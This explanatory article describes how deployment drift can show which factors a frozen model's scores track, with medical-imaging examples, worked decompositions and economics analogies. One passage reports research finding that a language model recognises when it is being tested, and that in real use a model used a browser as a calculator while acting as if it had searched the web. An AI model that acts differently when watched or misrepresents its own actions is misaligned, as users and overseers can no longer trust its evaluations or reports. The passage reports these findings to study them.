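# Using deployment drift to find out what a model's representations track

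## Background: tracked factors, drift and natural experiments

A machine-learning model learns from past data and then makes predictions on new data. After release, the new data change as different people use the model, years pass, or an organisation deploys it in a new place. These changes provide evidence about the model, though engineers usually treat them as a threat to accuracy. Two properties that were correlated in the training data may no longer be correlated in the new data, and the model's scores may then track only one of them.

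Chest X-rays are a simple example. Most patients stand for the image, and the beam passes from back to front. Patients who cannot stand sit or lie with the plate behind them, often in front of a portable scanner, and the beam passes from front to back. Aslani and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors*, note that the front-to-back view makes the heart look larger relative to the chest. Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia model on its own images, and its sickest patients are the ones who get the portable scanner. A high score could reflect either lung disease or the scanner. Either would predict pneumonia well at this hospital, so high accuracy on more of its images fits both explanations. If the two always occur together, which one the score reflects is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited images of the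 same kind could not determine it.

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, where most images were portable scans of inpatients, 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled images from these two hospitals by each hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.) A neural network trained on both sets reached 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, where knowing the hospital doesn't help.

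The same network scored 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. That drop is weak evidence on its own, because the Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, all outpatients. Zech and colleagues therefore trained more networks on sets whose pneumonia rates they chose. These networks relied more on which hospital an image came from when the hospital was a better predictor of the label. When the two hospitals had equal rates, AUROC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUROC rose to 0.899 on pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

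### What a model tracks, what it encodes and what causes the outcome

Scanner type and disease severity are latent factors, meaning properties of the case that the X-ray model does not receive as labelled inputs alongside the pixels. Feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a share of the model's output, can highlight a region of the image, but someone must still decide whether a pale patch there is disease or an effect of the scanner.

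Three questions about such a model are easy to confuse: what drives its output, what its internal states encode, and what causes the outcome in the world.

A model's score tracks a factor if the score changes when that factor changes and the others stay fixed. If an equally ill patient would score higher on a portable scanner than on a fixed one, the score tracks scanner type. A score can track several factors at once, to different degrees, so this one may also track severity. The same definition applies to a variable inside the model. An investigator can check for tracking directly with a controlled test, changing one factor and rerunning the same model. For scanner type, that would mean X-raying each patient twice, which few hospitals would allow.

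Encoding is a weaker property. An internal state encodes a factor if the factor can be read from it, whether or not the model uses it. Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that a probe measures what information is available in a representation but doesn't establish whether that information is used causally. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) started from the same problem in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. X-ray models may encode race and sex, but it was unclear how to establish that they used them.

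The gap between what a representation encodes and what a classifier uses can be large. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took the representations that six image models computed from 230,697 chest X-rays and probed them for 24 patient attributes. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the representation that the attribute predicted linearly, retrained a classifier for each of ten chest findings, and recorded how far its AUROC fell. Probes predicted the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing sex lowered the classifiers' AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, at 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. These figures measure only linear use, since a nonlinear classifier could still predict sex after the subtraction, with an AUROC of 0.97. And because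 the classifiers were retrained each time, the drop shows how much worse a new classifier does without the information, not what a particular deployed classifier was responding to.

Language models show the same split. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters could count how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was one, two or three equally often, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Probes still found letter-level information in the early and middle layers, which on its own would have suggested that the models could count. Datta and colleagues then copied internal states from one run into another and traced much of the failure to components in the last layers that lowered the probability of the correct answer.

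What causes an outcome is a question about the world, not the model. In *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) describe a skin-lesion model that was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph contained a ruler. Rulers appeared more often beside cancerous lesions. Removing the ruler would lower the model's score but would not change the patient's condition. So a factor can affect a model's output without causing the outcome, and a real cause of disease can have no effect on the output if the model never learned to detect it.

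### Deployment drift

Deployment drift is a change in the data a model receives after release that the investigator did not cause. Investigators study it by comparing environments, which are periods, sites or user groups whose data share one distribution. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual comparison in industry, between a reference batch whose true outcomes are known and a later batch whose outcomes typically are not yet known. For example, a bank has the model's score for a borrower immediately but may wait months to learn whether the borrower defaults.

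Drift has three common sources.

- Users. The mix of people changes, or the same people behave differently. Leest and colleagues use a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If customers start to listen less, the model receives lower activity counts.
- Time. Medicine, technology and record-keeping move on. American hospitals replaced the ICD-9 diagnosis codes, about 13,000 of them, with some 68,000 ICD-10 codes. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, found that intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019 fell into two clusters, before and after that switch.
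- Domain. The model goes to a new hospital, region or kind of task.

Several factors often change at once. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) trained a model on 2014 census data from California and ran it on 2018 data from other states. Place and time both differed, so either could have caused a change in the model's behaviour. The 2018 data from California differed from the training data only in time, so it is a better comparison for studying the effect of time.

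The speed of a shift also matters, because a sudden shift lets us compare before and after a particular date, while many other things can change during a gradual one. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) gives slowly rising life expectancy as an example of a gradual shift and the fall in deaths after a vaccine roll-out as an example of a sudden one.

A second classification goes by which part of the data changes. Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome the model predicts.

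| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the inputs, p(x) | the outcome given the inputs, p(y given x) | A new screening rule makes a laboratory test rarer in the records |
| Label shift | the frequency of the outcome, p(y) | how each outcome looks, p(x given y) | A bad winter brings more pneumonia, which looks as it always did |
| Concept shift | the outcome given the inputs, p(y given x) | possibly the inputs | A hospital begins to count "possible pneumonia" as positive |

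The screening example comes from *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (2024), which also gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of concept shift. Hospital admissions moved sharply towards high-risk patients, and models that forecast hospital occupancy no longer fitted. The X-ray data contain something similar to the change in what counts as positive. Zech and colleagues report that their Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility, while the other two hospitals' labels were stricter, so the same image could be positive in one set and negative in another.

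The terms vary somewhat between papers. Fernández-Narro and colleagues call label shift "prior probability shift", and Leest and colleagues use "feature drift" for any change in p(x). The categories also overlap, since label shift normally changes p(y given x) as well. For example, when pneumonia becomes more common, a doubtful image is more likely to show pneumonia than before.

It also matters which mechanism changed first. A mechanism is one part of the process that generates or records the data and can change on its own. In the streaming example, recorded activity might fall because customers listen less, which raises the number who leave. It might also fall because a database fault records zeros for customers who still listen as much as before. Leest and colleagues point out that both produce the same drop in the recorded inputs. In the faulty records, a zero no longer indicates that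 a customer is about to leave, so the fault looks like concept shift even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

### Natural experiments

A natural experiment compares a group or period changed by events outside the investigator's control with one that was not changed. In a well-known example from labour economics, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour on April 1, 1992. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and neighbouring eastern Pennsylvania, once before the increase and once after it.

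Employment in New Jersey could have changed that year for many reasons, such as a weak economy, so Card and Krueger used Pennsylvania as a control group. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) explains that Pennsylvania's minimum wage did not change and that the labour markets near the border were similar, so whatever else affected New Jersey should have affected Pennsylvania too. Card and Krueger compared the changes in the two states and found no effect on the number of employees. They also made a comparison within New Jersey, using restaurants that already paid more than $5.00 and so had little to adjust.

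Neumark and Wascher challenged the result in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, using payroll records from 230 restaurants. The standard deviation of employment changes was three times as large in Card and Krueger's telephone data as in these records. Card and Krueger (1998) replied in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* that the restaurants in the payroll records reported at different intervals (weekly, biweekly or monthly), and that after correcting for this they saw no difference in the growth of hours between the states. According to the Nobel account, later research has found small negative effects of minimum wages. Much of the dispute was over how to measure employment, which the choice of control group could not settle.

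In *Natural Experiments* (2020), Titiunik defines a natural experiment as an observational study in which something external decides who gets the treatment. She rejects the description, often given, that chance assigned the groups. An external decision-maker such as a state legislature does not choose at random, so the study may still be confounded, meaning that an effect credited to one change belongs in part to another.

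The same idea applies to a deployed model with little change. Suppose one hospital replaces its portable scanners in March, a second hospital keeps its old ones, and both run the same pneumonia model. The first hospital's patients from before March are one control group, but a weaker one because respiratory infections also fall in spring. Looking at New Jersey alone was not enough for the same reason, since other things could have changed over time. The second hospital is a better control, provided that its patients follow the same seasonal pattern. Wards in the first hospital that never used portable scanners could also serve as a control, as the high-wage restaurants did. Each comparison requires overlap, meaning comparable patients on both sides. If average scores fall at the first hospital after March and hold steady among similar patients elsewhere, scanner type becomes a good candidate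 for something the score tracks.

Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, formalize the analogy by treating a base environment as the control group and other environments as treated groups. Some drift fits the analogy badly. Kelly and colleagues warn that a new algorithm may change clinical practice and therefore the data it later receives. If doctors send high-scoring patients for a second, portable scan, the model's scores influence which patients get which scanner, so the change of scanner is no longer external to the model being studied.

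### Why a frozen model is easier to study than an economy

In one respect the investigator of a model is better placed than Card and Krueger were. A frozen model is one whose weights, instructions and thresholds stay fixed over the comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (2019) used the word "locked" for medical algorithms of this kind, which return the same result each time they receive the same input. Call the model f. Its average score in environment e is

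m(e) = ∫ f(x) p_e(x) dx,

where p_e(x) is the distribution of inputs there. Subtracting the average before the shift (environment 0) from the average after it (environment 1) gives

m(1) − m(0) = ∫ f(x) [p_1(x) − p_0(x)] dx.

Because f is the same on both sides, the whole difference comes from the inputs. A concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged therefore cannot change a frozen model's scores, though it can make them much less accurate. This makes scores cleaner evidence than accuracy of what the model tracks.

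A social scientist has no such guarantee. The economist has to assume that restaurant owners would respond to a given wage in 1993 as they would have in 1992, or that any change in their response was the same in both states. The economist also cannot rerun 1992 with the old wage. An investigator with stored images can rerun the model on all of them and record its output directly, without a telephone survey.

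The advantage holds only if the model is frozen. A hospital may adjust the alarm threshold, or a company may replace a language model or edit its standing instructions without telling its users. Any of these changes makes f differ between the periods. Many language models also choose their words partly at random. When such a model is frozen, the distribution of its answers to a given input is fixed, and the investigator needs repeated runs to estimate it.

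A frozen model is a fixed function of its inputs, but not necessarily of the factors that produce those inputs. Disease, scanner, posture and other factors together produce an image, x = h(disease, scanner, posture, ...), and the model f turns the image into a score. Freezing the model fixes f but not h. Montagna and Locatello have to assume that the function corresponding to h in their framework stays the same in every environment while the distribution of the latent factors shifts. In a hospital, that assumption can fail unnoticed. For example, a software update on the scanner may sharpen the image, so that the same patient with the same pneumonia gets different pixels and a different score from the same model.

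## How a shift separates factors that moved together in training

Images from the hospital that trained the pneumonia model could not be used to separate the effect of disease from that of the scanner. A later shift makes this possible if it changes the share of patients with pneumonia and the share of portable images by different amounts.

1. Name the rival factors. Here they are disease and scanner type. The calculation divides the credit only among the factors on the list, so the list should include everything likely to affect the image.
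2. Measure each factor independently of the model. The hospital's records show which scanner took the image, and a laboratory test or a later diagnosis can establish the disease. If the hospital instead counted pneumonia patients by the model's own scores, a rise in scores due to the scanner would look like a rise in disease.
3. Find a shift that moved one factor much more than the other, or several shifts that moved them in different proportions.
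4. Run the frozen model on images from both sides of each shift and compare the mean scores.
5. Solve for each factor's weight, which measures how strongly the score tracks that factor.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the same quantity for a factor C that is either present or absent:

effect of C = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)].

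E stands for the average, and do(C = 1) means making C present without changing the other factors. Selecting the cases where C is already present gives a different answer, because patients with portable images in the training hospital were also sicker.

A shift is easiest to interpret when it changes only one factor. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes a British breast-screening programme whose AI recalled 13.0% of women after local calibration. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled that rate. The upgrade could not have changed how many women had breast cancer, so the AI's score must have responded to how the machines processed the images.

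### The linear form

Most shifts change several factors at once, and the investigator needs an equation to divide the credit. The simplest one is

m(1) − m(0) = Σ w_j [z_j(1) − z_j(0)] + r.

The left side is the change in the mean score. On the right, z_j(e) is the mean of factor j in environment e, w_j is the factor's weight, and r is a remainder. If a factor is either present or absent, its mean is the share of cases that have it.

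The equation follows if the factors' effects on the score add up. Suppose patients with factors z_1, z_2 and so on have an average score of c + Σ w_j z_j in both environments. Averaging over the patients in an environment gives m(e) = c + Σ w_j z_j(e), and the constant c cancels when we subtract one environment's average from the other's. The remainder contains the effects of factors missing from the list, interactions between factors, sampling error, and any change in how the scanner turns a patient into an image.

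Economists use a similar equation to study wage gaps. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* splits the gap between two groups into a part explained by differences in their average characteristics and an unexplained part. Analysts usually attribute the unexplained part to discrimination, but it also includes the effects of anything they did not observe. Similarly, a large remainder in the drift equation doesn't show which missing factor produced it.

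Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial AI on 22,673 mammography images from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. After adjustment for breast density, age, family history, previous surgery and whether it was the woman's first screening, the mean score on the AI's 0 to 100 scale was 6.41 for the Philips machine, 16.60 for the Siemens and 15.79 for the GE. The scanner weight for Philips relative to Siemens was therefore about −10 points.

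Differences in cancer rates cannot explain this. Only 130 of the women had a cancer that the screening found or that appeared within a year, and even giving them all a score of 100 would raise the overall mean by less than 0.6 points. Differences between the six sites are a more serious problem. Each site used a single machine at any given time, so the estimate also includes anything else that differed between sites, such as how staff positioned the women.

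### Two shifts and two weights

The following numbers are invented. A hospital's pneumonia model gives scores between 0 and 1, and the hospital records two shifts.

| | Change in share with pneumonia | Change in share of portable images | Change in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift A | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.32 |
| Shift B | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.14 |

Write a for the weight of disease and b for the weight of the scanner, and assume that the remainder is zero. Shift A gives

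0.1a + 0.5b = 0.32.

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. Disease could have a weight of 0.2 and the scanner 0.6, or disease 0.7 and the scanner 0.5. Disease could even lower the score, with a weight of −0.3, if the scanner's weight were 0.7. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every weight must be between −1 and 1, and shift A narrows the scanner's weight to between 0.44 and 0.84. But the disease weight could still be anything from −1 to 1, so shift A alone can't show whether the model responds to pneumonia at all.

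Shift B adds a second equation:

0.4a + 0.1b = 0.14.

Multiplying 0.4a + 0.1b = 0.14 by five gives 2a + 0.5b = 0.70. Subtracting the equation for shift A, 0.1a + 0.5b = 0.32, leaves 1.9a = 0.38, so a = 0.2 and b = 0.6. The score tracks both factors, but a portable scanner (b) raises it three times as much as pneumonia (a) does.

Separating more factors generally requires more shifts. If an unmeasured third factor, such as patients' age, changed at the same time, both weights could be wrong.

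### When the shifts are too similar

The second shift helps only if it moves the factors in clearly different proportions from the first. Suppose shift B had raised the share with pneumonia by 0.12 and the share of portable images by 0.5, almost as shift A did. With the same true weights, the mean score would rise by 0.324. Subtracting the equation for shift A would then leave 0.02a = 0.004, which still gives a = 0.2 if every number is exact.

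An error of 0.01 in that score change makes the result useless, because dividing by 0.02 multiplies the error by 50. If the hospital measured a rise of 0.334, the disease weight would come out as 0.014 / 0.02 = 0.7. If it measured 0.314, the weight would be −0.3. With the original shift B, the same error would leave the disease weight between about 0.17 and 0.23.

Statisticians call this near-collinearity. The scanner's weight is less uncertain, ranging from 0.5 to 0.7, because both shifts changed the scanner factor a lot. The hospital could still predict how scores would respond to another shift of the same kind, since all these pairs of weights give nearly the same answer, but it could not predict the effect of an epidemic that raised the amount of disease without changing the scanners. Collecting more images reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the factor measurements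 or a small remainder, and either could produce an error of 0.01.

### Nonlinear models and comparison within strata

A neural network need not add its factors up. A portable scanner might raise the score of a healthy patient a great deal and have less effect on a patient whose score is already high because of pneumonia. Here is an invented set of mean scores with that pattern:

| | Fixed scanner | Portable scanner |
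|---|---|---|
| No pneumonia | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Pneumonia | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The portable scanner adds 0.6 to the score for patients without pneumonia and 0.3 for patients with it, so no single weight describes its effect. Suppose half the patients have pneumonia and half the images are portable. If the patients with pneumonia are the ones on the portable scanner, the mean score is 0.5. If the hospital instead sends only patients without pneumonia to the portable scanner, the mean is 0.65. The shares of pneumonia patients and portable images haven't changed, so the linear form predicts no change, and the whole rise of 0.15 goes into the remainder.

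The solution is to compare cases within strata, which are groups that are alike in the other factors. The investigator compares images from portable and fixed scanners among patients with pneumonia, and separately among patients without it. This requires images in all four cells of the table. Drift is useful because it can fill the two cells that were almost empty in the training hospital. For a factor with many levels, such as severity, the strata have to be narrow, and each needs enough cases on both scanners.

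Mean scores within strata, unlike overall means, can also be used to check for factors the strata leave out. If the strata capture every factor that matters, a frozen model should give each stratum the same mean score before and after the shift, apart from sampling error. If a stratum's mean changes by more than that, something else about the patients or the images has changed.

A single weight for the machine's effect on mammography scores can be misleading. In the study by Blum and colleagues, the median score across all women was 3 on the Philips machine and 10 on the Siemens, a gap of 7 points. Among women whose screening found a cancer, the medians were 28 and 75, a gap of 47. Only 33 of those cancers were found on the Philips machine, but the difference between the two gaps is very large. An average over all women hides most of the machine's effect on women with cancer.

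### What an unmoved score shows

Sometimes a factor changes and the mean score doesn't. Suppose the share of portable images rises by 0.5 while the patients stay the same, and the mean score moves by no more than 0.01. In the linear form, the scanner's weight is at most 0.02 in either direction, which is good evidence that the score barely tracks the scanner. If the share had risen by only 0.02 with the same result, the weight could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5.

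A model can give almost no weight to a factor that predicted the label well in training. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars and only 10% of the vertical bars were red. The network learned not to use colour, and its prediction stayed the same when they changed a bar from red to green. A correlation-based explanation method still gave colour an importance of 1.0, the score it would give a concept the network relied on completely.

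The mean score can also stay the same because effects cancel. With the weights from the invented hospital, a rise of 0.3 in disease and a fall of 0.1 in portable images would leave the mean unchanged (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6 × 0.1). Opposite effects in two strata can also cancel. Investigators should therefore check the spread of scores and each stratum as well as the mean. When the factors are labelled inputs, feature attributions can help too. *Explanation Shift* (2023) reports that changes in attributions can reveal more about a model's behaviour than changes in its inputs or predictions.

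Nor does an unmoved score show that the model has failed to encode the factor, or that its predictions are still accurate.

### The objection from controlled tests

Unlike an economist studying an economy, an investigator can rerun the model on any input at any time, so the reason to wait for drift isn't obvious.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give the reasoning behind this objection in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish an object's real features from the numbers entered into the algorithm, which can be set separately even if the features always occur together in the world. Their example is a model f(x_1, x_2) = x_1, used where the two features are always both 0 or both 1. No amount of such data can show that x_2 is irrelevant, and one version of the Shapley value, a common method of feature attribution, splits the credit equally between the two.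 But changing x_2 alone and rerunning the model shows that the output stays the same.

This objection largely succeeds for a loan model with separate inputs for income and age. An X-ray model has no separate input for the scanner, but investigators can edit the image. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a COVID-19 classifier on positive images that all came from one dataset and negative images that all came from another. It was right on 99.1% of real test images from the same two sources. They then used an image generator to remove the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 positive images, leaving in place the marks that revealed the source. The classifier should have called these edited images negative, but it did so for only 5.5% of them.

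They also ruled out bad editing as the cause of the failure. A second classifier, trained on positive and negative images from the same source, scored 74.4% on the real images and 76.0% on the edited ones. So they found the shortcut with a controlled test, without any drift. There are three replies to the objection, each with limits.

### Factors that nobody has listed

An investigator can edit only factors that someone has thought of. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that people must first examine the data and the model by hand and guess how the model might fail. Drift requires no such guess, because if scores change and the listed factors do not explain the change, something is missing from the list.

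An obvious weakness of this reply is that a large remainder doesn't identify what changed. Someone still has to work that out, though software can help. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 read a few samples from two sets of text and propose how they differed. A second model then checked each proposal on a larger sample. On 76% of 54 tasks, the best system's top five proposals included one close to a human description. In another seven tasks, its best proposal was only correlated with the right answer, as "people need shelter" is with "there is an earthquake". GPT-3 is now several generations old, but even a better language model's description of how two datasets differ wouldn't establish which difference the deployed model responded to.

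### Edits that produce unrealistic inputs

Changing one of two linked factors can create a case that could not exist. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) discusses methods that shuffle one feature among the cases and measure how much the predictions worsen. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling one of them makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model has to extrapolate.

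One simulation used ten features whose contributions to the outcome were known. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling feature values made random forests and neural networks appear to rely on that pair more than on three other features that contributed just as much. For linear models, shuffling ranked the features correctly. In a simpler case, one feature had no influence on the outcome. A random forest mostly ignored that feature in regions with training data but responded to it in regions without any.

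The shuffling test was in a sense right about that forest, because the forest did respond to the irrelevant feature at those points. Janzing and colleagues could fairly say that this is how the function behaves. The disagreement is over which inputs matter. Every possible input matters to someone looking for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, but someone who wants to know what drives decisions about real patients should care about the inputs those patients produce.

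*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes several better tests, which stay close to real cases. One divides a feature's range into short intervals and moves each case only from one end of its interval to the other. This avoids most impossible combinations, but it can't test what happens when two features that usually move together end up far apart. A real shift can separate them that far in inputs that actually occur.

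Image generators have a related problem because they learn from the same kind of data as the model under test. Doctors treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) with a chest drain, so the two usually appear together. Pérez-García and colleagues found that an earlier editing method removed the drain along with the pneumothorax. Their own method needs a mask outlining the region that must stay unchanged, and they still cannot guarantee that nothing else changes.

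Text is easier to edit, but the result can depend as much on the setting as on the edit. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) examined language models that screen job applicants. Earlier tests had suggested that a simple instruction could remove bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between demographic groups. This is better evidence for testing with realistic inputs than for waiting for drift, because the researchers found the bias with a controlled test.

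A language model may also recognise that it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own past runs as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Recognising a test when asked does not mean that the model acts on that recognition during the test. In the alignment tests, its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs. Even so, a controlled test may change the intended factor correctly while the model responds to the fact that it is being tested.

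Williams and colleagues kept real conversations up to a user's message and had a model write the next reply. This let them compare how one fixed model, GPT-5.4, answered conversations logged under the previous model and conversations logged under GPT-5.4 itself. Changing the conversations altered the rate of any type of misbehaviour by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Replays have limits, especially when the model uses outside tools. One type of misbehaviour, using a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 21 times as common in real use as the replay had predicted.

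### Outcomes that only the world supplies

Rerunning a model on an edited input produces a new score but no new outcome. An edited X-ray, for example, has no patient who later recovers or gets worse. Testing whether the model still predicts pneumonia after doctors adopt a new treatment requires outcomes from real patients.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because it concerns accuracy rather than what the score tracks. Scores alone are enough to find the weights. Even estimating accuracy doesn't always require new outcomes. Leest and colleagues do it by reproducing an observed shift on older data with known labels. Their method works as long as they reproduce the right mechanism, but it doesn't account for a new relation between inputs and outcomes.

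### From drift to a controlled test

The objection and the replies are compatible if researchers use drift to form a hypothesis about which factor matters and a controlled test to check it.

Researchers noticed that pneumothorax classifiers did badly on images that showed a chest drain but no pneumothorax, which suggested that the classifiers were detecting the drain. Such images are rare, and the test set that Pérez-García and colleagues used contained only 16, so they made 628 more by editing the pneumothorax out of other images and keeping the drains. One classifier was right on 93.3% of the real test set but on only 17.9% of the edited images. A second classifier, which had also learned to outline drains and pneumothorax separately, scored 81.7% on the edited images, so faulty editing explains little of the failure. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported a similar result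 without editing any images. Performance fell when images with drains were excluded from two large datasets.

Controlled tests can also show that a hypothesis explains less than it seemed to. Many researchers had observed that language models recall a fact better when its terms often appear together in the training text. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited the documents in which the terms appeared together and repeated that part of the training. They found that appearing together did not fully explain how well the models recalled facts. The model is not frozen in this test, because the test concerns what the model learns from, but the logic is the same.

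An explanation of the model, such as a heat map of the pixels that influenced it, may be a poor substitute for the controlled test. In *Distribution Shift Through the Lens of Explanations*, Steinhardt describes how his team built models with deliberate defects, including reliance on spurious cues, and found that explanations mostly could not distinguish them from normal models. The team had more success when they used a description of the data to find a suspected shortcut, constructed a shift that broke it, and observed that performance fell.

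The check needs fresh data because, with enough candidate factors, one of them will match the change in scores by chance. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) guards against a similar risk by splitting each collection of text in two, using one half to propose differences and the other to validate them. Someone investigating drift can split patients or weeks in the same way.

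Some evidence suggests that comparing existing cases is a good source of hypotheses. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) had a language model write pairs of texts, such as two versions of a CV, that differed in one concept and whatever followed from it. They used the pairs to measure each concept's true effect on five models, then tested how well different methods estimated those effects. Matching methods, which compare a text with similar texts that differ in the concept, did best overall but still made substantial errors. The texts were also synthetic.

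A weight estimated from drift can also be checked with the controlled test. In the invented hospital, the scanner's weight was 0.6, so editing fixed-scanner images to look portable should raise their scores by about 0.6. If the scores rise by only 0.1, the edits may have missed whatever the model responds to in a real portable image, or something else may have changed along with the scanners and the 0.6 includes its effect.

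## Attributing a change in predictions or accuracy to its sources

The linear drift equation divides a change in the mean score among measured factors. But monitoring teams often know only that a model's accuracy fell or its average prediction rose, and have the variables recorded before and after. Several methods use these records to split the change into parts, which usually add up to the whole change but don't always show what the model was relying on.

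### Replacing one mechanism at a time

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each variable then has one mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes. Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the distribution of the whole dataset:

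p(x_1, ..., x_n) = Π p(x_j given the direct causes of x_j).

One method assumes that each mechanism can change without the others changing. To explain a change in some quantity, such as the mean of one variable, it replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones in turn and records how much each replacement changes the quantity.

The real-data example compares two groups instead of two periods, but the calculation is the same. It uses 1994 American census records for 30,718 people to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000 a year. In the graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income, which gives three mechanisms: education, occupation given education, and income given both. Almost the whole gap came from occupation given education, and the other two mechanisms contributed close to nothing.

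The analysis included people's level of education but not the subject they studied. Men and women with the same level of education often study different subjects, which lead to different jobs, and Budhathoki and colleagues offer this as part of the explanation. If they are right, a difference in subject, which was missing from the graph, appeared as a difference in how education leads to occupation. Any analysis of this kind can attribute the effect of an omitted variable to the mechanism of a variable that remains.

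Random variation also matters, because estimates differ even between two samples from the same population, so a mechanism that didn't change would still receive a small share of the credit. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first test whether a variable depends on which sample a case came from once the variable's direct causes are known. If it doesn't, they can set the share for that variable's mechanism to zero.

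The causal graph is harder to check because several graphs often fit the same data. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that the shares are not identifiable unless the graph is.

### Splitting a fall in accuracy

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply the same replacement to a model's performance. Let V(S) be the change in a frozen model's performance when only the mechanisms in the set S take their new form. If there are n mechanisms, the share of mechanism d is

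share(d) = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [V(S with d added) − V(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other mechanisms, and |S| is the number of mechanisms in S. This is the Shapley value again, applied to mechanisms instead of input features. It equals the effect of replacing d, averaged over all orders of replacing the mechanisms one by one.

Two mechanisms have only two possible orders, so the calculation is short. Here is an invented model whose accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.70:

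| Inputs | Outcome given the inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.85 |
| New | Old | 0.80 |
| Old | New | 0.78 |
| New | New | 0.70 |

If we replace the inputs first, they cost 0.05, and the changed outcome relation then costs another 0.10. If we replace the outcome relation first, it costs 0.07, and the inputs then cost 0.08. Averaging the two orders gives

inputs: −(0.05 + 0.08) / 2 = −0.065

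outcome relation: −(0.10 + 0.07) / 2 = −0.085.

The shares add up to the full fall of 0.15. Separately, the change in the inputs would have caused a fall of 0.05 and the change in the outcome relation a fall of 0.07, which add up to 0.12. The other 0.03 arises only when both changes happen, and the Shapley value splits it equally. If the changes were instead applied in a single order, the outcome relation would look twice as harmful as the inputs when the inputs changed first, but slightly less harmful when they changed second.

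#### Whether to average over orders

Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, object to this averaging, although Janzing also co-authored the 2021 method. They study business metrics, not model predictions. In their main example, revenue is units sold times average price, and the price affects how many units people buy. They argue that a Shapley average includes orders that change an effect before its cause, which the causal graph rules out. They instead replace causes first and attribute to each later variable only the change that its causes don't explain.

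In the invented example, the inputs come before the outcome, so this rule attributes −0.05 to the inputs and −0.10 to the outcome relation. In simulations where both price and units changed, the ordered split was closer to the true contributions than the Shapley average was.

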